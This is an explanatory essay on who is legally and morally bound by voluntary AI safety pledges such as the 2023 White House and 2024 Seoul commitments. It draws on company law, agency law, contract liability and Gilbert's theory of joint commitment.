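# Who Is Bound When an AI Organization Makes a Safety Pledge

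## What a pledge is and who might be bound by it

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI organizations, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to a set of promises about their most advanced models. In the most drastic of these, the organizations commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds that they set themselves. The quotation comes from the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Such a promise is a pledge, which is a public promise about future conduct that no law requires. The Seoul text uses the term "voluntary commitment" for the same thing. Each organization on the list is a signatory, whether or not anyone signed a document.

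The subject of the Seoul sentence is "organisations", but people train models, and some of them work for a subsidiary or an outside firm. Suppose a subsidiary of one of the sixteen organizations trains a model whose risks exceed the threshold, a researcher leaves and builds such a model elsewhere, a contractor releases one, or a customer alters an acceptable model until it is dangerous. In each case somebody has done what the pledge forbids, but whether anybody has broken the pledge depends on who the bound party is, meaning the person or organization that is in breach when the promise fails.

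Most of the concepts needed to work out who a pledge binds come from company and employment law, and long predate AI. The examples below are mostly American, as are most of the best-known signatories. Other countries' rules differ in detail.

### Companies, groups and the people who work for them

A legal entity is a body, such as a corporation, that can own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Lawyers also call it a "legal person", which FindLaw's *Legal Person* defines as a body with many of the rights and responsibilities of a human being, above all the ability to take part in a lawsuit. A corporation also pays its own taxes, as Open Casebook's *Corporations* notes. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cedric Kushner Promotions, Ltd. v. Don King* (2001), Justice Breyer wrote that the basic purpose of incorporation is to create an entity distinct from the people who founded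 it, own it or work for it. A corporation and its employee are different legal persons even if the employee owns the whole company, so a corporation's promise is not automatically its chief executive's promise.

Large companies are usually groups of such entities. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the compendium of US agency rules, defines a parent as a person that controls one or more other persons, and a subsidiary as a person that another controls. "Affiliate" is a broader term. Under the securities rules in the Code's *Definitions of terms* (2011), it includes any company that controls another, is under its control, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. For example, Alphabet is the parent of both Google and the driverless-car company Waymo, so Google and Waymo are affiliates.

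Rules differ on how much ownership counts as control. Under one test used by the FTC, the US agency for competition and consumer protection, a firm controls a company if it holds 50 percent or more of the company's voting securities. If two firms each hold half, both are the company's ultimate parents, and the company belongs to both groups. A joint venture owned equally by a company that has signed a pledge and one that has not would therefore belong to both companies' groups.

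Controlling a subsidiary does not by itself make a parent company liable for what the subsidiary does. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about the federal hazardous waste cleanup law, the Supreme Court overruled lower courts that had held parents liable merely because they controlled a subsidiary's overall affairs. According to the account on FindLaw, the Court returned to the "bedrock principle" that a parent is not liable for the acts of its subsidiaries. In Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, the law firm that argued the case for Bestfoods described two ways a parent can still be liable. A court may "pierce the corporate veil", disregarding the separation between the two companies, when owners have abused that separation. Or the parent may be liable for its own conduct, if it ran the polluting facility itself and not just the company that owned it.

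The legal scholar Pargendler (2024) warns against reading too much into this separateness. A corporation is distinct from its shareholders because it has its own rights and duties, but this does not mean they are insulated, so that its acts can never count against them. Pargendler argues that lawyers and scholars repeatedly infer the second from the first. This matters for pledges because a reader who sees a famous company's name under a promise will probably think of the whole group, while a lawyer may think of one registered company within it.

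A corporation acts only through agents, people with authority to act on its behalf. *Agency and Employment Law*, a textbook chapter from the University of Iowa, gives the example of General Motors, which "itself cannot build cars or do business". Its officers and employees, all of them its agents, do these things. When an employee injures someone in the course of the job, the employer is liable, even if it had expressly forbidden the act. The traditional limit comes from *Joel v. Morrison*, an English case of 1833 in which a speeding cart ran down a man on the highway. The judge reasoned that a master is liable for a servant who makes a detour while on the master's business, but not for one who has gone "on a frolic of his own". Courts have since moved toward asking whether the employer could have foreseen the conduct.

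A contractor is an outside person or firm that works for an organization without being its employee. According to the US tax authority, the IRS (2017), a worker is generally an independent contractor if the payer has the right to control only the result of the work, not what the worker does or how. Calling someone a contractor on paper does not make them one. The Iowa chapter quotes a North Dakota agency's warning to estate agents that such forms are "meaningless if the worker is in fact an employee". A business is ordinarily not liable for a contractor's wrongs, but there are some duties it cannot hand over. For example, a homeowner who hires a firm to dig a sewer trench is still liable if the firm leaves the trench unguarded and a passer-by falls in.

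These rules determine who pays for an injury, but a company can break a pledge without injuring anyone. They are still the closest thing to an established account of when one person's act counts as an organization's.

### Pledges, contracts, licences, policies and statutes

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, usually because each side has given the other something in exchange (lawyers call this consideration). It has identifiable parties, whose duties under it are limited to its terms. A pledge to the world at large often lacks both the exchange and the second party. A licence is permission from the owner of software or an AI model for other people to use it on certain conditions. Those conditions apply to the user, whereas a pledge applies to whoever makes it.

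A company policy is a set of rules that an organization writes for itself and can rewrite. AI companies' safety frameworks, their published rules for testing advanced models and acting on dangerous results, are policies. A pledge can require a company to have one, as the Seoul text does. When a policy and a contract conflict, the contract may override the policy. The University of Iowa chapter describes a 2021 case, *Cheli v. Taylorville Community School District*, in which a school district's handbook allowed it to dismiss staff at any time for almost any reason unless otherwise provided, but its agreement with the union listed grounds for dismissal "for reasonable cause". A federal appeals court held the district to the agreement.

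A pledge has only the scope its makers give it, and they can usually withdraw, whereas a statute applies to everyone who fits its definitions, and they cannot opt out. In July 2026, for example, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed an AI safety law that covers the largest models. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes these as models that generate more than $500 million in annual revenue and are trained with massive computing power.

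### The candidates

The legal entity on the list of signatories is the usual bound party. Everyone else needs some further link to the promise.

Individual staff are seldom bound by a company's pledge, because an engineer who never signed it has promised the public nothing. The employer can require staff to respect the pledge, through an employment contract or a policy, but the engineer then owes that duty to the employer. An engineer's work may still put the company itself in breach. If a researcher trains a forbidden model as part of the job, the company has, for practical purposes, trained it. Training the model secretly, on company machines and against orders, is closer to what the law calls a frolic, in which an employee acts outside the job and the employer is generally not liable, although the company has a weaker excuse if it could have foreseen this.

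After leaving, the researcher is no longer the company's agent, and a model trained elsewhere is not the company's model. The company can still be liable for commitments the researcher makes in its name. In the textbook's example, a buyer named Arthur charges more lumber to his former employer's account the day after his job ends. The employer has to pay because nobody told the lumber yard that he had left.

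Executives usually promise on behalf of the company. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release for the Seoul pledge, quotes Tom Lue as general counsel and head of governance at Google DeepMind and gives the other company representatives' positions too. According to the Iowa source, an agent who wants to avoid personal liability on a contract should sign the same way, for instance as "Jane Doe, Agent for BigCorp". An executive who writes "I will" in a personal capacity is personally bound, even after changing jobs. An executive who promises in the company's name without authority may not bind the company, but the company can adopt the promise later by announcement, by conduct, or sometimes by silence.

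Whether a pledge binds the signer's affiliates is a harder question. Under the reasoning of *Bestfoods*, a subsidiary that trains the forbidden model does not put its parent in breach unless the parent's own people ran the training or the pledge expressly covers affiliates. That reading fits the pledge's wording, but a parent that pledges not to build a dangerous model and then has a wholly owned company build it has done what the public understood it would not do. Limiting the pledge to the company that signed it is easier to defend when the subsidiary signed and the parent did not, because a subsidiary has no power to direct its owner.

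A successor is whoever takes over a company, its assets or its rights after a merger, sale or restructuring. Ordinarily, the surviving company in a merger inherits the other company's contracts, while a buyer of assets takes on only the obligations it agrees to. A pledge that is not a contract fits neither rule well, so whether it carries over depends largely on what the new owner announces.

Contractors and customers promise nothing to the public by doing business with a signatory. To extend the pledge to them, the signatory needs a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges a supplier or customer to keep a promise made by the other party. Without one, the contractor who releases the dangerous model is not in breach, but the company that hired the contractor to release it very likely is, because it promised not to deploy the model and paying someone else to do so is a way of deploying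 it. The company has a weaker connection to what a customer does when altering a model, since it may have had no say in the alteration. The complaint against the company would be about its earlier decision to supply the model. Under the Seoul text, signatories are to consider "foreseeable use and misuse" when they assess risks, and the company might have foreseen what the customer did.

### Why a model cannot be the bound party

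Some promises have a product as their grammatical subject, such as "our models will refuse requests for help with weapons." A model cannot own property, make a contract or pay damages, and courts do not accept it as a substitute for the company behind it. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a passenger could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, it argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible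 for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal member found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

California has since enacted a similar rule. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from pleading that the system autonomously caused the harm. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. It leaves other defences open, such as evidence that the defendant could not have foreseen the harm. Other states have legislated directly on personhood. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI. Idaho and North Dakota had already passed laws of this type, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post critical of such laws,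 counts Tennessee as a fourth. One motive is to stop companies from using software to avoid liability. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill wanted to prevent them from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

The law could in principle hold an AI system to its own promises, as it does corporations, which are not human either. Some scholars would give AI agents a corporate kind of personhood so that the law could create incentives for them to behave safely. As the law stands, however, "our models will refuse" is a promise by someone about a product, much like a carmaker's promise that its brakes will work. The reader still has to work out who is making the promise. It is normally the developer, but one company may develop a model, another modify it and a third use it, and California law lists all three activities.

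### Four questions to ask of a pledge

Accountability under a pledge depends on who can be said to have broken it, who may complain, what evidence would show a breach, and what consequence follows.

On a first reading, the Seoul sentence applies to every listed organization, but the list mostly uses familiar short names rather than the full names of registered companies. It has "Google" where the UK government press release has "Google / Google DeepMind", and neither mentions Alphabet. The text does not mention affiliates, successors or contractors. Since each organization sets its own thresholds, the natural reading is that each is responsible only for its own promise, not for those of the other fifteen.

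The text names no promisee, meaning a person or body to whom the organizations make the promise and who may complain if they break it. Two governments announced the pledge, and signatories are to share some confidential information with their home governments, but this doesn't give a government the right to insist that a signatory stop. Members of the public can object, as they can to anything a company does.

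Showing a breach would require a threshold clear enough to test, an assessment showing that the model's risks stayed above it despite the company's precautions, and proof that the company went ahead. The company writes the threshold and normally makes the assessment. It may also withhold details from the public if disclosing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. This makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company crossed a threshold, though it is quite easy to see whether the company has published thresholds, as the pledge also requires. A company with a vague or very high threshold could release almost anything without breaking this sentence of the pledge.

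AGORA's copy contains no penalty and no procedure for imposing one, so the remaining consequence of breaking the pledge is damage to a company's reputation. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. In the same press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

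## What philosophy and contract law say about promises made by groups

Suppose ten AI labs publish the sentence "We will not train a model above threshold T without an outside test," where T might be an amount of computing power and an independent body runs the test. A year later, one lab trains a model above T without the test, while the other nine keep their word.

On the distributive reading, "we promise" means that each member promises separately. The labs' sentence is then short for ten promises, each about one lab's own conduct. Only the seventh lab has broken its promise, and the other nine are still bound by theirs because no lab's promise depends on what another lab does.

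On the collective reading, the group makes a single promise, as one body, that the ten of them will not train untested models above T. That promise has failed, but it is harder to say who broke it and whether the other nine are still bound by any part of it.

In ordinary English, "we" can mean each member separately or the group as a whole. "We are wearing coats" is true of each person, while "we surrounded the house" is true only of the group.

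### Joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert gives the best-known philosophical account of the collective "we". Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, starts with two people, Mike and Jane, who agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. Philosophers usually treat an agreement like this as an exchange of promises. Gilbert argues that if that were right, Jane would still owe it to Mike to feed the dog even after he failed to walk it. She thinks that the two obligations in a typical agreement begin and end together, and that separate promises cannot explain this.

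Gilbert's alternative is a joint commitment. Each party openly expresses readiness to be committed along with the others, and everyone knows that everyone has done so. Only then do they become committed, as one. No party can cancel the commitment alone, and if one party breaks it, "it is broken for all". Gilbert compares it to two people holding a string taut between them, which neither can do alone.

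If the ten labs have made a joint commitment, the third lab cannot leave without the agreement of the other nine. When the seventh lab trains its model, it alone is at fault, but the commitment no longer binds the other nine. This is an awkward result for a safety pledge, because an untested model is as dangerous as it was before. The nine may still have a moral duty not to endanger people, but in Gilbert's view that is a different kind of obligation, which doesn't come from the agreement.

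The rule against leaving unilaterally is only a default. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) imagines Patty and Fred walking up Fifth Avenue together for as long as it suits them both. Patty can stop whenever she likes, because both understood from the start that either could. A pledge that allows any lab to withdraw on 90 days' notice would work the same way.

The account also restricts who may complain. In another of Gilbert's examples, Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José stops. Marta can demand that he carry on and rebuke him if he doesn't, but it is not obvious that a bystander can do either. By the same reasoning, the nine labs can call the seventh to account, but a member of the public who has only read the pledge may not be able to, unless the labs also promised something to the public.

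Gilbert holds that even coerced agreements create obligations, though breaking them may be right, all things considered. On her view, a lab that joined the pledge only because a government pressured it would still owe the other nine its compliance. Her argument is about everyday agreements, and courts have their own rules on duress.

### "If the others do"

A lab that fears losing ground to competitors might promise to hold back only "if the others do". This could mean "if the others promise" or "if the others hold back", and Gilbert distinguishes the two. In the first case, the condition is met once all ten have signed, so the promises are unconditional from then on and the results are the same as on the distributive reading.

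In the second case, each lab has promised to hold back only as long as the other nine do. The seventh lab is in breach, because the others were holding back when it trained its model. The other nine labs' condition is no longer met, so they may train untested models without breaking any promise.

So far the result is the same as under a joint commitment, but it differs if the third and seventh labs both train untested models on the same day. Both would have violated a joint commitment, but neither has breached its conditional promise, because each lab's condition failed when the other trained its model. All ten labs could train untested models at once without any of them being in breach. Gilbert also observes that conditional promises of this type give nobody a reason to act until they have grounds to expect that the others will. A pledge worded this way therefore needs some way for each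 lab to check on the others.

### The individualist objection

Many theorists doubt that joint commitments are needed. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, calls their position "singularism", the view that social theory should use only the intentions, beliefs and other attitudes of individual people. Everyone accepts that these attitudes exist, so Ockham's razor seems to favour adding nothing else. On this view, the labs' "we" is convenient shorthand for ten separate commitments.

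Gilbert replies that individual attitudes can't explain why a party to an agreement has the standing to demand that the others keep to it. José may expect Marta to be disappointed if he stops, and it may be wrong of him to disappoint her. But it doesn't follow that Marta in particular has a right to his company. Gilbert argues that a joint commitment does explain Marta's standing, because she helped to impose the commitment and that entitles her to hold José to it.

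Defenders of the view that an agreement is an exchange of promises have tried to explain what links the parties while keeping the promises individual. *Agreement as Joint Promise* (2011) finds this link in the parties' motives: each promises because she believes that she will do so if and only if the other does, and both are aware of this. This would explain why none of the labs would have signed alone. It would not by itself show that the nine are released when the seventh defects, since people often remain bound by promises after their reasons for making them have gone.

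The two sides also differ about insincere pledges. Gilbert holds that a group can have a goal that none of its members personally shares, so ten labs that signed a pledge while each secretly planned to train an untested model would still be jointly committed. An individualist can say that the labs never shared a plan and only made ten misleading statements, though each lab may have wronged whoever believed it. Gilbert's view is more useful to outsiders here, because they can't see a lab's intentions but can read what it signed.

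### Organizations as agents

Gilbert's examples mostly involve people, but the parties to the labs' pledge are organizations. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organization can be an agent with beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members. Their argument relies partly on a puzzle about voting.

Suppose a lab's three-person safety committee has to decide whether a planned training run would break the pledge. It would if and only if the run is above T, no outside body has tested the model, and the pledge covers this type of model. Each member rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so each thinks the run is allowed. But each claim has a two-to-one majority, so if the committee votes on the claims separately and accepts what follows, it must conclude that the run would break the pledge, which no member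 believes.

Organizations need such procedures to keep their decisions consistent over time. List and Pettit conclude that an organization's attitudes are not simply the sum of its members' attitudes. They believe an organization can bear responsibility if it faces a significant choice, can understand what is at stake, and controls what it does.

Critics answer that committee members know how the procedure works and vote strategically to get the result they want. In their view, treating the group as an agent hides the strategic voting that explains its decisions. This is a good reason to look inside a company when asking why it broke a pledge. It is a weaker objection to saying the company is bound, since the company adopted the position even if its members voted strategically.

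List and Pettit's conditions fit a single lab much better than they fit the ten labs together. The ten companies have signed the same sentence, but they have no common procedure for making decisions. If they set up a council that could rule on what counts as an outside test and order a member to stop, the council might qualify as an agent. It could then breach the pledge itself, for instance by ignoring the seventh lab's plans. Even then, the group's failure would not settle whether each member had failed. In a paper on collective guilt, Gilbert argues that "we are to blame" implies neither that I am personally to blame nor that I am blameless.

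### The problem of many hands

Inside the seventh lab, the board approved a timetable that left no room for an outside test, a manager scheduled the training run, somebody neglected to book the test, and an engineer started the run. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) calls this the problem of many hands. He described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

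Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects that holding only the organization responsible treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever they did. He still thinks society needs penalties for organizations, and that these don't depend on whether organizations are moral agents, since a fine can compensate and deter either way. But individuals bear the consequences and have to carry out the reforms, so somebody must still work out what each of them did.

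Thompson thinks this is more feasible than it looks. A common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which an engineer might offer about a colleague and a lab about its competitors. If the excuse worked for one person, it would work for all the others, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had there been no other sufficient act. He also recommends describing the failure narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused an oil spill but possible to say who skipped a safety precaution on the rig. Similarly, in the seventh lab it is easier to find out who should have arranged the test than who is responsible for all the harm the model did.

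Some of the harm will remain unaccounted for, because the damage an organization does can exceed anything its members did individually. Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to oversee the organization's structure and correct its defects. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster.

Official language can make it harder to tell who is responsible. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) criticizes the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for writing that "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled". A reader who wanted to redesign the agencies could not tell from these phrases who was supposed to do that work. A pledge that "models will be tested" has the same defect from the start, because it leaves out who will test them.

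### When an officer's words bind the company

A court would need to establish that a lab made the pledge before asking what the lab owes under it. This might be unclear if, for example, the seventh lab's head of policy agreed to the pledge at a conference but the board never voted on it.

The lab is bound if she had actual authority, meaning that the lab had led her to believe she could make such promises for it, either by telling her so expressly or by giving her duties that imply it. If she lacked actual authority, the lab may still be bound through apparent authority, which exists when the lab's own conduct gives outsiders reasonable grounds to think she speaks for it, for example by sending her to the conference as its representative. Apparent authority is why Arthur's former employer had to pay for the lumber.

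An agent cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming to have it. The outsider's belief that the agent has authority must also be reasonable given the size of the promise. People can expect a head of policy to speak for the company on testing, but they might wonder whether she could commit it to giving up its next main product.

A trade association might also make the promise on the labs' behalf. Under the older American rule in *When Obligors Are Bound Jointly*, members of an unincorporated association are bound to the extent that they authorized its officers or one another to bind them. Joining an association to share research would not by itself authorize its director to promise that no member will train a model above T.

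### What each lab would owe

Now suppose the promise is a contract, and a hospital chain has paid the ten labs for it. The seventh lab's untested model causes the chain $10 million in legally recoverable losses.

The chain can recover from the other nine only if they promised something about the seventh lab's conduct. *Plurality of Obligors and of Obligees*, part of the international contract principles from the intergovernmental body UNIDROIT, applies its rules on shared liability only to parties who owe the same obligation. If one subcontractor is responsible for a new aeroplane's wings and another for its electronics, they do not share liability. On the distributive reading, the labs are like these subcontractors because each promised to have its own models tested. The seventh therefore owes $10 million and the others owe nothing.

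In *When Obligors Are Bound Severally*, the contracts scholar Samuel Williston cites a Pennsylvania decision about an agreement similar to the labs' pledge. Shareholders had agreed "each with the other that no one of them would sell" without first offering the stock to the rest. Like the labs, they had promised not to do something until they had taken a preliminary step. The court held that their obligations were separate, or "several" in legal language.

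The result changes if all ten labs promised that none of them would train an untested model. They then owe the same obligation, and the law has several ways of dividing liability for it. The sums below assume equal shares where liability is divided.

| Type of obligation | Most the chain can recover from the seventh lab | Most it can recover from each of the other nine | Whom it sues |
|---|---|---|---|
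| Several, each lab liable for its own conduct | $10 million | Nothing | The seventh lab |
| Several, each lab liable for a share of the loss | $1 million | $1 million | Each lab for its share |
| Joint | $10 million | $10 million | Generally all ten together |
| Joint and several | $10 million | $10 million | Any one lab, or all ten together |

The chain never receives more than $10 million in total. The table has two "several" rows because lawyers use the word in more than one way. According to *Nature Of Liability Of Two Or More Promisors*, "several" can even describe a contract in which each promisor takes on the entire liability. Under such a contract, any lab could again owe the full $10 million.

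The type of obligation matters most if the seventh lab goes bankrupt and can pay nothing. The chain loses the full $10 million if each lab is liable only for its own conduct, and $1 million if each owes a share. Under joint or joint and several liability, it can collect the full amount from the other nine labs. These last two types differ mainly in procedure. The Australian law firm Clayton Utz explains in *The distinction between joint, several, joint and several liability* that joint and several liability usually makes it easier to sue one party alone, which helps when another is abroad.

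A lab that pays the others' shares can recover the money from them. If the second lab paid the whole $10 million, it could ask the other nine for $1 million each, though the innocent labs would have a good argument that the seventh should bear the entire loss. Under UNIDROIT's rules, if the chain accepted $600,000 from the seventh lab in full settlement of its $1 million share, the other nine would still owe $9 million, and the chain would have given up $400,000. A judgment against the seventh lab would not bind the others, so the chain might have to prove its case again.

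Contracts often do not specify which type of obligation they create. UNIDROIT presumes joint and several liability when parties owe the same obligation, unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. Williston's early twentieth-century treatise presumes joint liability but treats "we each promise" as creating separate promises. A Washington, D.C., statute reproduced in the D.C. Council's *Joint Contracts* treats contracts by two or more people as joint and several whether or not they state this.

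These presumptions seem to make every lab liable for the whole group whenever a contract says only "we". But Williston describes an exception for subscription lists, on which people promise to pay the sums written beside their names. Courts presume that these obligations are separate, since it would be odd to list individual sums if everyone were liable for all of them. The Seoul pledge resembles a subscription list because it has separate thresholds.

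Contract law also differs from Gilbert's account on what happens after a breach. Gilbert holds that the seventh lab's defection releases the other nine. In a contract with the hospital chain, all ten labs are on the same side, and none can use another's failure as an excuse. If their obligations are separate, one party's failure to perform leaves the others' obligations unchanged, according to the commentary on Trans-Lex, an online collection of commercial law principles. If the obligation is joint, the chain decides whether to treat a serious breach as ending the contract. The nine are released automatically only if the contract makes their promises conditional on the seventh lab's compliance.

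### Relying on a promise that is not a contract

In the United States, promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable even without the exchange that a contract usually needs. The usual test, from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, has three conditions: the promisor should reasonably expect somebody to rely on the promise, somebody must rely on it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. In *Ricketts v. Scothorn*, an 1898 Nebraska case, a man gave his granddaughter a promissory note for $2,000 so that she would not have to work. She gave up her job, and after his death the court made his estate pay.

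Suppose the hospital chain had no contract, but cancelled its own $2 million testing programme after reading the labs' pledge. The chain would have to show that the labs should have expected hospitals to do this, which is difficult if the pledge was addressed to nobody in particular. Even if it succeeded, the court could limit the award to what justice requires, perhaps the cost of restarting the programme instead of the full $10 million. The chain could also claim only against labs that had promised what it relied on, which would mean only the seventh lab if each had spoken just for itself. English law, by contrast, generally allows promissory estoppel as a defence but not as the basis of a claim.

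Philosophers recognize a similar duty. Gilbert gives the example of someone who regularly brings food to a homeless neighbour without having promised to. The neighbour comes to depend on it, and the giver may then be morally required to continue. For Gilbert this duty comes from the reliance, so it can exist without any agreement. A lab that encourages hospitals to depend on its testing could acquire such a duty even if its pledge bound nobody.

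### What only the wording can settle

Once people agree on how to interpret a pledge, they can use theory to determine who is in breach and to show that some claims about the pledge are inconsistent. For example, a lab cannot claim that the ten labs are committed as one body and also that it may leave whenever it likes, unless the others understood this at the outset. But no theory of groups can establish what the labs meant by "we". That depends on their words and the circumstances in which they published them.

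A few words in the pledge would often settle who is bound. "Each of us, for itself alone, will not train" makes ten separate promises. "None of us will train, and each of us is liable for all" makes every lab answerable for a breach by the seventh. Adding "as long as the other nine do the same" releases the other nine after the first breach, while "whether or not the others comply" keeps them bound. The labs could also name the body to which they make the promise and the officer in each lab who must arrange the test.

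## Who is named in the joint AI safety pledges of 2023 to 2026

AI companies' joint pledges contain little explicit wording about who is bound. The three best known are the commitments the Biden White House published in July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, and an accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in all three. A government published or announced each one, which is partly why it is hard to tell who is promising what to whom.

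### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments on AI. The announcement names the companies, but the White House document that contains the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, refers only to "several companies". The document does name models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, to show how powerful a model must be before some of the commitments apply.

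The document's sentences usually have "companies making this commitment" as their subject. A company is therefore bound if it has made the commitment, and only evidence from outside the document can show that it has. The phrase appears under each of the eight headings, always with "commitment" in the singular, so a company could in principle make some of the commitments and not others. But the administration presented all seven companies as making all eight, and the document provides only for companies that want to promise more than that.

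In the July document, "we" refers only to the administration, which writes that "we will work with allies and partners" on an international code of conduct. Strictly speaking, then, the document is a government's description of promises that companies have made, and a company could have objected that the description was wrong. But OpenAI and Microsoft published their own posts about the commitments on the same day, and a company that announces a promise as its own has adopted it, no matter who wrote it.

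The verbs vary in how much they commit companies to doing. Companies "understand", "recognize" or "acknowledge" some things, and it is hard to see how they could breach a promise to recognize something. Elsewhere they "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams. The section on security is more concrete. Companies "will treat" the unreleased weights of their most powerful models (the numbers that make up a trained model) as core intellectual property, which includes storing the weights securely, running a programme to detect insider threats, and giving access only to people who need it for their jobs. An investigator with access to a company's records could check whether it had done these things, but the public could not.

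This text describes staff as people the company must supervise and outsiders as people whose help it should seek. Independent experts are to take part in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and people who report flaws may receive rewards. None of these people promises anything. The document also doesn't mention affiliates or successors. It requires watermarks or similar labels on audio and images from "any of their publicly available systems", but doesn't specify whether "their" includes a subsidiary's systems. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, so most people would probably count an image generator on LinkedIn as Microsoft's, though a lawyer who starts from *Bestfoods* might not.

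The July document comes closest to identifying a promisee in its introduction, which states that companies "have a duty to do right by the public". This statement comes before the list of commitments. It expresses the administration's opinion about what companies owe and gives nobody a right to complain.

The commitments also have an unusual expiry clause. Companies "intend" them to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". An intention is weaker than a promise, since a person can honestly intend something and later change their mind. The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count. European Union rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and a California law on the transparency of frontier developers took effect in January 2026. A company could argue that these have ended its commitments. A critic could reply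 that the administration meant federal rules, since it promised in the same document to pursue bipartisan legislation, and that neither the EU rules nor the California law covers all eight subjects of the commitments, which include using AI to fight cancer and climate change. The text also doesn't specify whether the commitments lapse one at a time or all together.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Scale AI, joined in September 2023, but they agreed to a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. It keeps the same subject and expiry clause but leaves out the introduction, and with it the duty to the public. It adds that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their roles in developing AI, and it compares a company's new models with that company's own best model instead of the industry's.

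The September text also adds that companies share information about risks "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Under this wording, a company that prepares training data for other developers could learn that one developer's model is dangerous and stay silent because it had signed a confidentiality agreement with that developer. The July wording has no such exception. The exception is roughly the reverse of a flow-down clause, because the contract limits the pledge instead of extending it, and the company decides which contracts to sign.

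### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul text improves on the American one by including a list of names, under a statement that "the following organisations have agreed". But that statement is still two governments reporting what the organizations did. Further down, the text calls them "the undersigned organisations", although the list is at the top and there are no signatures at the bottom. In its press release, the UK government said that the companies "agreed" and "signed up", and that the two governments "secured commitment" from them.

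If the governments secured the commitment, they have the strongest claim to be its promisees. A minister could ask a company why it had not published a safety framework, since the company had told the government it would. But the text does not entitle the minister to an answer, and the South Korean and British ministers quoted in the press release wrote about expectations and progress without mentioning rights.

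The press release supports the distributive reading, since companies "will each publish safety frameworks". Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, quoted in the release, called the pledge "a joint commitment to best practices", but probably not in Gilbert's sense of a commitment that the parties can only make and cancel together. By February 2025 the UK government had also added more organizations to the list, according to its web page for the commitments. This is easy to explain if each organization promises separately, because a newcomer doesn't change what the others have promised. Under a joint commitment, the existing parties would have to be ready to be committed together with the newcomer.

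The evidence that each organization agreed is uneven. The press release quotes representatives of thirteen of the original sixteen. An outsider would expect some of them to have the authority to commit their companies, such as Amazon's general counsel and the chief executives of Cohere and Zhipu.ai. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder, spoke for Inflection AI, and Dan Hendrycks, listed as "Safety Advisor", spoke for xAI. An adviser would not normally have authority to make promises for a company, and Hendrycks made none. He said only that the major companies "agree on basic safety standards". The release has no statement from Mistral AI, Naver or Samsung Electronics, so the main evidence for them is the governments' list and whatever they did later. A company that knew it was listed and did not object would find it hard to claim afterwards that it never agreed.

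The list in the commitments has "Google", while the press release has "Google / Google DeepMind". The slash could mean that there are two signatories, or that Google's promise includes its AI laboratory. The press release's total of sixteen suggests one signatory, since counting the two separately would make seventeen. The difference could still matter, because the text calls for organizations to share information with their "respective home governments". Google is an American company, while DeepMind began as a British one and still has its headquarters in London. The British government would have a stronger claim to see Google DeepMind's confidential risk assessments if the laboratory had made its own promise.

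The word "organisations" is broader than "companies", the word used in 2023. The broader term is needed because one member of the list, the Technology Innovation Institute, is a research centre owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. This ownership makes its "home government" an odd choice to check whether the institute has kept its pledge.

Like the American commitments, the Seoul text allows for change, but it has no end date. Instead, the organizations' approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as they publish the change and their reasons for it. These approaches are set out in eight numbered paragraphs, and paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high. A company might therefore argue that it can revise even this promise if it explains why, which would leave publishing an explanation as its only firm duty. The counter-argument is that only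 the methods may change, because the clause on change does not apply to the text's three outcomes, one of which is that organizations effectively "identify, assess and manage risks". The second reading seems better, because a promise to stop would be worth little if a company could drop it when it became inconvenient, but the wording allows both.

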